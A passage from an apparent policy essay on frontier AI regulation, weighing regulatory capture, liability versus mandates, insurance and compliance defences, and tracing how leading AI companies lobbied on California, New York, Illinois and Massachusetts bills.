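He contrasted this with Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry created after a toxic leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to follow the programme, to regain public trust and discourage new laws. Lyon argued that such programmes are unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can still demand regulation if the voluntary measures fall short. This argument is less reassuring for catastrophic AI risks, because a disaster could be the first clear sign that the measures have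 failed.

Anthropic sent a signal like DuPont's when it reported that it had added safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost. Lawmakers could have treated this as evidence that every leading developer could afford classifiers, but none of the three states required them. On this point the American laws look more like the product of Responsible Care, because the industry's shared practices took the place of a stricter standard.

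A regulator that keeps copying the best current practice can also change what companies develop. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, argued that firms innovate strategically when regulators cannot commit to a standard in advance. A developer that could run a new safeguard more cheaply than its rivals would have reason to publicise it and hope that it became compulsory. A developer that found the safeguard expensive might prefer not to show that it worked.

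### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to resist regulation, because policymakers see less need for binding measures once a company has adopted voluntary ones. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one. They say the voluntary measures can serve both to improve safety and to resist regulation, and do not claim that the measures are ineffective.

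Their main example is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous when they use them to decide which safeguards a model needs, but describe the science as too young when lawmakers propose binding rules. In 2024, Amodei argued in response to SB 1047 that the field's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called risk evaluations "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help develop them.

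The two claims can both be true, because a test may be good enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability but not good enough to show that it lacks one. It is then reasonable for a company to add safeguards after a bad result and for a legislature to hesitate to write a particular test into law. But the argument fails when a company relies on a good result to release a model, because a test that is too unreliable for a regulator to judge the model safe is also too unreliable for the company to do so.

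Those who argue for waiting also need to say when the waiting should end. Amodei did so in June 2026, when he said that the risks had become concrete enough for compulsory testing. That is evidence against the idea that he only wanted an excuse to wait indefinitely, although developers in the United States had two more years without compulsory tests.

Government research does not solve the problem. Yew and Judge note that the UK's AI safety institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. Such an institute could reassure the public without giving it any way to check the companies' claims. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly criticizes the American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it treats as a sign that the government had deferred to the industry's expertise.

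According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the AI sector is so exposed to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and power is concentrated in a few companies. Officials who cannot test a model themselves must rely on the people who built it. High stakes make the public more willing to accept rules, and a small group of companies can organise more easily than a large one.

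Metcalf worries most about rules that enrich incumbents and shut out smaller developers. But the conditions he describes would also help companies weaken rules, so we cannot predict from those conditions which kind of influence will prevail. An official who relies on a developer's experts may believe those experts when they say a competitor's model is dangerous, and also when they say a costly safeguard is unnecessary.

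In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the risk of capture is a reason to avoid laws written for particular technologies and to rely instead on general legal principles that courts already apply. Metcalf favours caution and reviews ways to reduce the risk, but finds the existing proposals inadequate.

### The case for starting from existing practice

Supporters of the first laws reply that lawmakers had little to start from except the companies' own practices. In 2023 and 2024 the companies held most of the evidence about their models' dangers and what safeguards cost. A legislature that tried to set a detailed standard might have required a useless test or banned a harmless model. Requiring what several companies already did was at least feasible, and disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules.

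Wei and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They suggest that reporting and monitoring requirements could reduce agenda-setting and information management, two of the channels in the table, because governments would have more information and could check what companies told them. One interviewee complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Under a voluntary system, a company can choose to disclose less whenever openness becomes inconvenient. California's reporting requirements now limit that choice for large developers.

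Disclosure provides limited evidence because companies still choose most of the tests. If a developer never measures how often its classifiers miss a dangerous request, lawmakers cannot learn from its report whether they need a stricter standard. Outside evaluators with enough access could measure this, but California and New York don't require developers to use them.

Demands for more evidence can also delay regulation. Yew and Judge cite research by Stephen Casper and colleagues that compares some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tactics of the tobacco industry and of opponents of climate regulation. A disclosure law makes companies produce evidence, but it differs from a delaying tactic only if someone acts on that evidence. California's yearly review covers the law's definitions, but not whether its duties are strong enough.

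About nine months after California's SB 53 became law, Illinois went further by requiring audits. Regulation there was not limited to what companies already did, although the state strengthened the checking without requiring a higher level of protection.

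## The case for liability in place of mandates

A liability rule makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards and lets them choose their own precautions. It appeals to people who fear that leading developers will shape mandates in their own favour, because it has no compute threshold or list of duties for a company to influence.

### Sacks's reply to the call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin reported that he accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his other complaint: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

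Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument, telling a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI companies liable for what they build (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he reportedly said the government would not become a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). But the waiver Amodei had asked for concerned agreements between competitors and would not have protected a company from lawsuits by people its model had harmed.

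Sacks would accept some mandated transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview. He also agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe AI should face lawsuits. He disagrees with Amodei mainly over government approval before release, which he has called a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

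### How liability changes the follower's calculation

Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a developer $10 million and adds a 1% chance that its model will cause $5 billion of harm. If the developer must pay for all the harm, skipping the safeguard adds $50 million to its expected liability, five times what it saves, so even a developer that cares only about profit will keep the safeguard. In the two-firm example, where skipping earned each firm an extra $10 million, this expected liability would have the same effect as a fine.

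Liability has several advantages over a mandate. It applies to a follower whose model falls just below a compute threshold, and no official has to decide which classifier is good enough. Developers can use cheaper ways to prevent the same harm, and a startup with a harmless model should expect to pay very little.

The argument fails when the developer cannot pay. A developer with only $500 million in assets would go bankrupt before paying the full $5 billion. Its expected bill is therefore 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

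| Developer's assets | Expected bill for skipping | Result of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | Gains $5 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $5 billion or more | $50 million | Loses $40 million |

In this example, a wealthy leader pays for the safeguard, while a follower with few assets skips it and keeps the savings. Liability alone would therefore leave the careful company exposed to the kind of competitor that supporters of mandates worry about.

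A large enough disaster would exceed even the leading developers' assets. If skipping a safety measure adds a 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A company with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay only $5 million of that.

Developers also expect to pay less if victims might lose in court. In the first example, if victims had a one in six chance of winning, even the richest developer would expect to pay only about $8 million and would skip the safeguard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that fault is hard to trace in complex AI systems, and that lawsuits take years and may end in payments too small to matter to the companies. It therefore favours personal liability for executives as well. An executive could not pay for a catastrophe either, but might fear personal ruin more than a loss to shareholders.

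Liability can affect safety spending through profits as well. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. If the provider becomes liable for accidents, each accident costs it more, so it has more reason to invest in preventing them. But liability also makes the business less profitable, which limits what the companies can invest. Which effect is larger depends on how accident costs behave. The provider may also pass its liability costs on to the other firms by charging more for access.

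### When regulation does better

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four general considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over mandates if companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can choose precautions that suit its product. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do. But governments may know more about some threats, such as which steps in making a weapon terrorists have failed at in the past.

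Developers' limited ability to pay for the largest harms favours regulation over liability, as the example showed. So does the chance that a developer would escape a lawsuit. People who fall ill in an attack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a developer that kept no records would have little evidence to hand over.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must also check companies that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, where checking a handful of developers costs little compared with the harm a catastrophe could do.

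By these tests, liability suits everyday harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, and regulation suits rare disasters. Shavell thought society already broadly followed this pattern, with more regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that lawsuits can deal reasonably well with many harms from the use of AI. It questions whether lawsuits should govern the development of frontier models, because judges and juries would have to decide how much care a developer owed to people harmed by its customers' misuse.

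### Why economists recommend using both

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that society generally does better with both liability and regulation than with either alone. A regulator that cannot tell which companies are more dangerous must set one minimum standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed that standard, while the standard still binds companies that expect to avoid paying damages.

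This reasoning relies on companies escaping lawsuits or lacking the money to pay damages. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason, which applies even to rich companies that victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the company can't predict how much care that is, it may take too little or too much.

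Extra care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it improves the company's chance of avoiding liability if one happens. But the company counts only the accident costs it expects to pay, so it may take less care than would be best. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology for which nobody yet knew what a court would require, and AI is in a similar position.

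Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on care. It thinks a court is equally likely to demand spending of $0, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million or $40 million. If an accident happens and the developer has spent less than the court demands, it pays the full cost of the accident. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Expected accident cost | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost without a floor | Developer's expected cost with a floor of 10 |
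|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 32.0 | Illegal |
| 10 | 18 | 28 | 20.8 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 31 | 30.2 | 30.3 |

Spending 20 on care would be best for society, but the developer spends 10. At that level it has a three in five chance of having to pay for an accident, so it expects to pay 10.8 of the 18, plus the 10 it spends on care.

Now suppose a regulator sets a floor of 10, and this rules out the most lenient court and leaves the other four demands equally likely. A developer that spends 10 now has a three in four chance of having to pay, which raises its expected cost to 23.5. Its expected cost if it spends 20 is 22.5, so it spends 20, which is the best level for society, although the law requires only 10.

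The floor works so well here because it changes what the developer expects from courts. If the developer thought lenient courts would adopt the floor as their standard, its chance of having to pay would not change, and the developer would stay at 10.

Kolstad and colleagues concluded that, in general, a regulator should set a lower minimum safety standard when liability also applies than when the standard stands alone. In a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one further, mild assumption.

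Their result somewhat supports modest mandates. A minimum standard that looks too low by itself may be reasonable if developers also face lawsuits, but it is harder to defend where developers could not pay damages or victims could not sue.

Injuries that money cannot repair are another reason to use both liability and regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* found that negligence liability alone can work badly when compensation is only partial, as it is after a death, and when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. The second condition does not fit a bioweapon attack well, because the victims could do little to avoid it.

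### Making developers pay for disasters that have not happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to extend liability to catastrophes that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed holding developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He also proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse.

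Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases. He reasons that courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the legal system, so they must collect them earlier, when a lesser failure shows that the developer was risking such a catastrophe.

Suppose skipping a safeguard adds a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, and a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million, most of which the developer would not have to pay. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises by 10% of that, or $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

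Setting that figure requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by large factors, so one court might award $100 million and another $10 billion for the same accident. The punitive award in this example is also 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Judges may consider harm that was likely to happen, but the Court has barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case.

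The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first and coming to light. A developer might fix the failures that are likely to lead to lawsuits and neglect a danger that would give no warning. It would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses, since each could cost it a billion dollars. The incident reporting duties in the state laws would help courts here, which is one way a mandate can make liability work better.

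Compulsory insurance is meant to solve the problem of limited assets. If the developer with $500 million had to insure against the full $5 billion, a fair premium would be $50 million higher without the safeguard, so skipping the safeguard would no longer save money. A developer with few assets has little reason to buy that much insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover damages it could otherwise leave unpaid.

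This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there, because charging every developer the same premium would give none of them a reason to be careful. Insurers would therefore have to inspect models and safeguards, much as a regulator would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate only as far as liability extends. It predicts that they will do better under rules that do not depend on fault, because companies then have fewer arguments against paying.

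*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund. Federal law caps their total liability, which makes insurance possible but weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Nuclear operators also need a licence and face constant inspection, so the industry combines liability with mandates.

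The paper acknowledges that liability would create new barriers to entry, but notes that some scholars expect AI to become a natural monopoly anyway. That does little to answer the concern if several companies are still competing for the lead, as R Street found. A leading company can absorb the fixed cost of a $50 million premium, but a startup may not be able to, which is the same complaint Sacks makes about Amodei's plan. If the premium reflects real danger, though, the startup is paying for a risk it would otherwise impose on others.

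### The law in the United States

Someone harmed by an AI model in the United States can already sue under state law. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability case, the victim must show that the product was defective.

Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. If one unit leaves the factory with a fault, the maker pays no matter how careful it was. A dangerous AI model is more likely to have a defective design, and courts in many states then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That test is close to negligence, and a court would need much of the same technical evidence as a regulator to apply it.

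Courts have also not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. That ruling concerned the company's own user. A victim of a cyberattack would have a harder case, because the developer could blame the criminal who misused its model.

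Weil warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, so there may be nobody to hold responsible if no human chose to commit the crime. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent would be to blame.

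Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic about existing civil law at a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), saying that courts had long adapted old principles to new situations. But he too saw the need to prove intent as a limit on criminal law, and he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

One of several proposals in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also limit developers' ability to escape liability through their contracts.

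A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that Hawley presented the bill as targeting "reckless" design and deployment, whereas Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The difference matters because a developer can be unreasonable without being reckless, and recklessness is harder for victims to prove.

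Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would then not have to dispute what care a developer owed, but they would still face the risk that the developer could not pay.

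These bills complicate the administration's case, because Congress would not need them if existing law were enough. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who replied to Sacks that someone would still have to pass new laws or work out how to apply the old ones. Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation, because negligence law applies to AI companies whether or not Congress acts.

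### The European Union's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their cases. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), courts could have ordered companies to disclose documents or logs needed to support a plausible claim. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's failure to meet a duty had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

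A revised Product Liability Directive will do some of what the abandoned proposal would have done. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order disclosure, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

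However, only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, property damage and loss of data. A patient injured when a cyberattack disabled a hospital's equipment might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover lost income.

The EU dropped a liability proposal in February 2025 and kept the AI Act, so developers there face both the duties in Article 55 and claims for defective products. Constantin's portrayal of Europe as having already made the choice Sacks recommends is therefore misleading.

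### Whether compliance should be a defence

If developers face both a mandate and liability, lawmakers must decide what happens when a company follows the mandate and its model still causes harm. One possible answer is an approval process that, in Sacks's word, "supersedes" liability, so that government approval would protect the company from lawsuits.

American law varies on whether regulatory compliance protects a company from lawsuits. Food and Drug Administration approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law over the device's safety, but approval of a prescription drug's label usually does not stop patients from suing over inadequate warnings. In ordinary negligence cases, meeting a legal standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the company should have done more.

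If complying with a safety mandate were a complete defence against lawsuits, developers might do no more than the mandate requires. Suppose a law requires a $5 million safeguard, and a further $10 million would remove a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm. A developer that was liable for the harm and able to pay for it would spend the extra $10 million to avoid an expected bill of $50 million. With the defence, it would have no financial reason to spend more than the required $5 million.

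Such a defence would also undermine Kolstad and colleagues' case for a modest minimum standard, which depends on liability to push companies beyond it. Without that pressure, the regulator would have to know how much care society wants and set the standard at that level.

Several proposals would nevertheless shield developers from some liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, similarly offered developers of certified models a defence against some injury and property claims.

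SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill separate from the state's audit law, asked developers for less in return for protection from liability. A frontier developer would not be liable for mass deaths or other critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could escape liability by publishing documents it had written itself. The bill would have the weakness of a disclosure law and would also remove the main pressure on developers to do better.

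Supporters of a defence reasonably worry that, after a disaster, a jury may find a precaution obvious that no expert had suggested beforehand. A developer that could pass every test and still face ruin might withhold a useful model or see little point in taking the tests. Protection from some lawsuits can also persuade companies to accept outside checks that lawmakers are not ready to impose.

*Keep the Future Human* suggests a more demanding approach. The most powerful systems would be treated as abnormally dangerous, and their developers would be strictly liable unless they could show that their systems were safe enough. Protection from that liability would depend on evidence about the system, so completing the steps in a statute would not be enough.

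Under the European directive, a court will presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet mandatory safety requirements. Meeting those requirements counts in the company's favour, but the company can still be liable unless the requirement itself caused the defect. Amodei's November principles also leave compliant companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so his plan is not the kind Sacks accused the companies of wanting.

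A compliance defence also makes the dispute over capture more important. A leader that helped to write an easy standard would gain immunity from liability and also burden its rivals. The immunity would be worth more to the leader than to a follower with few assets, which could never have paid the victims anyway.

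## Whether companies lobby as the capture theory predicts

If mandates mainly hurt rivals, the leading AI companies should all support them, and companies that are further behind should oppose them. The opposite worry is that industry weakens the rules, in which case the leaders should fight a strict bill, help to soften it and then endorse what is left. A company that sincerely fears the technology should support effective rules even when they cost it more than its competitors.

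For most of 2024 to 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the strongest models. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, were spending heavily to catch up. These five companies' letters, signatures and campaign money can be used to test the capture theory's predictions, although a company can also stay silent and let its trade association object.

### SB 1047 divided the industry in an unexpected way

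California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to intervene before anyone was hurt.

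Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee on 23 July 2024 that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes. It wanted the state to make developers publish a protocol but let them decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could penalise developers only for failing to publish or follow the protocol, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

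According to *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the legislature amended the bill on 15 August in response to Anthropic and others. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, has a sister organisation that sponsored the bill. The amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges. Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The letter was closer to a favourable assessment with a list of complaints, though many people took it as an endorsement.

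Several of Anthropic's requests that failed in 2024 match the law California passed a year later:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No new Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
| 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Refused | 15 days for most incidents |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | No such checks |
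| Courts weigh the quality of a developer's protocol after a catastrophe | Granted | No such provision |

SB 53 therefore resembles Anthropic's proposal without the part Anthropic considered its core. A working group of academics and industry experts that Newsom had appointed also recommended disclosure, so the resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's lobbying produced the law. But Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that under a law requiring only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval.

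OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the rules, but not to the duties the bill placed on developers.

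Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable for developing and deploying AI, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

The longest attack came from an investor, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. It argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones, and that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups because their training costs routinely exceeded it. It supported the last claim by pointing out that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to each model separately, so a startup that raised $150 million and trained three models at $40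 million each would not cross it. The firm's objection about modified models was stronger, since the version it criticised set no minimum cost for some of them. The final version covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047 would help big technology companies, and also that "nearly every major developer and investor" had pushed back against it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the bill would have helped the leading companies, at least some of them should have wanted it.

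Musk supported the bill on X, as JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) noted. xAI was then about a year old, trailed the leaders and had not yet published a safety framework, so it would have had more new work to do than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its next large model, Grok 3, probably exceeded the bill's compute threshold. Musk's bitter dispute with OpenAI seems an unlikely motive for his support, because the bill covered both companies.

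Both houses passed SB 1047 by about three to one, but Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's lobbyists had urged him to, but he gave different reasons. He disagreed with the view that California had no role in the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. But he began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so the economic argument against the bill may have influenced him more than the constitutional one.

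### SB 53 and the European Code of Practice

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the final vote. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI warned against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to a 1970 California environmental law that property developers blame for years of lawsuits over new housing. Albergotti also quoted an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

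OpenAI's request would not have hurt its rivals. OpenAI had signed the Code and a federal testing agreement, but so had Anthropic, and any competitor could have sought the same treatment. The request would have spared all of them California's separate duties. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by allowing the state to accept a federal standard for incident reports.

Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it, while saying that it could be improved.

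In Europe, some of the same companies had opposed rules they later agreed to follow. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied against parts of the AI Act that would bind general-purpose models. So did two smaller European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which persuaded the French and German governments to resist. The capture theory predicts opposition from the two European developers, because they were behind the larger companies, but not from OpenAI and Google.

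After the Act became law, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

A signature on the Code is weak evidence that a company wanted the rules, because the Act binds it either way and signing makes compliance easier to prove. Refusals are more informative. Meta was the only one of the five main American developers to reject the safety chapter, although it still had to meet the duties in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which would be most expensive for a follower with few safeguards, and objected to the parts of the Code that have least to do with catastrophic harm.

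The companies also split over whether states should make these rules at all. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google backed federal pre-emption of state AI laws, which Google wanted alongside a light federal framework. Anthropic opposed pre-emption. A leading company that relied on state laws to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to ask Congress to override them.

### New York, Illinois and OpenAI's change of course

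New York's RAISE Act drew opposition from trade groups that represent Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's Jack Clark also criticised the early version, which he thought was too broad and a risk to smaller companies. The capture theory holds that companies like Anthropic want rules that drive out smaller competitors, which would make his concern for those competitors unusual.

The bill New York's legislature first passed was stricter than the final law. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the bill originally included an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, blames OpenAI for much of the weakening. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that the company had pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the law close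 to California's, and that it had earlier worked to weaken California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Calvin is not neutral, since his group campaigned for the California bills and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over that work.

But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's lobbyist and chief global affairs officer, described something similar in friendlier terms. He told Politico that the company had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. He thought those states were bound to regulate AI, and that the choice they faced was what kind of regulation to adopt. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

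Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism". Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard. He modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely regarded as too favourable to the industry because people could not sue over violations.

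In April 2026 a member of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for Illinois bill SB 3444, which offered developers a liability shield in return for publishing safety documents. OpenAI said it backed approaches focused on reducing serious risk, according to PPC Land. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because its standard was so weak.

A month later OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a bill requiring annual audits. Anthropic endorsed it too. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors or settled auditing standards. CNHI reported that the state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to aim for a "de facto" national standard.

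The endorsement surprised Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to drop the audits and match the other two states. After Governor Pritzker signed the bill, OpenAI praised the audits in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, as a more rigorous form of accountability.

### Massachusetts splits the leaders

On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed AI rules as part of a $575.4 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules go further than the state's earlier bill, S. 2630, which left outside evaluation optional. Leading developers would have to let independent organisations assess the catastrophic risks of their frontier models at least every 120 days. The evaluators could look beyond whether a company had followed its own framework, and their findings would be public.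 The state could not use the findings to halt development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI opposed it. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

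OpenAI had stated its objection nine days before the vote, without naming Massachusetts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but warned other states against "policy creep" and technical reviews that federal experts could do better. At the federal level, he supported government-led testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and strong security standards. He also called the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, a productive step forward.

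The argument for federal testing has some merit, because federal evaluators can see classified information about weapons and a state would struggle to hire enough specialists. But Massachusetts would rely on outside organisations instead of its own staff, which answers part of the objection. OpenAI was also asking a state to wait for a federal law that did not yet exist.

In August the Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the Senate's rules, and lawmakers were still considering them at the end of October.

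### Campaign money

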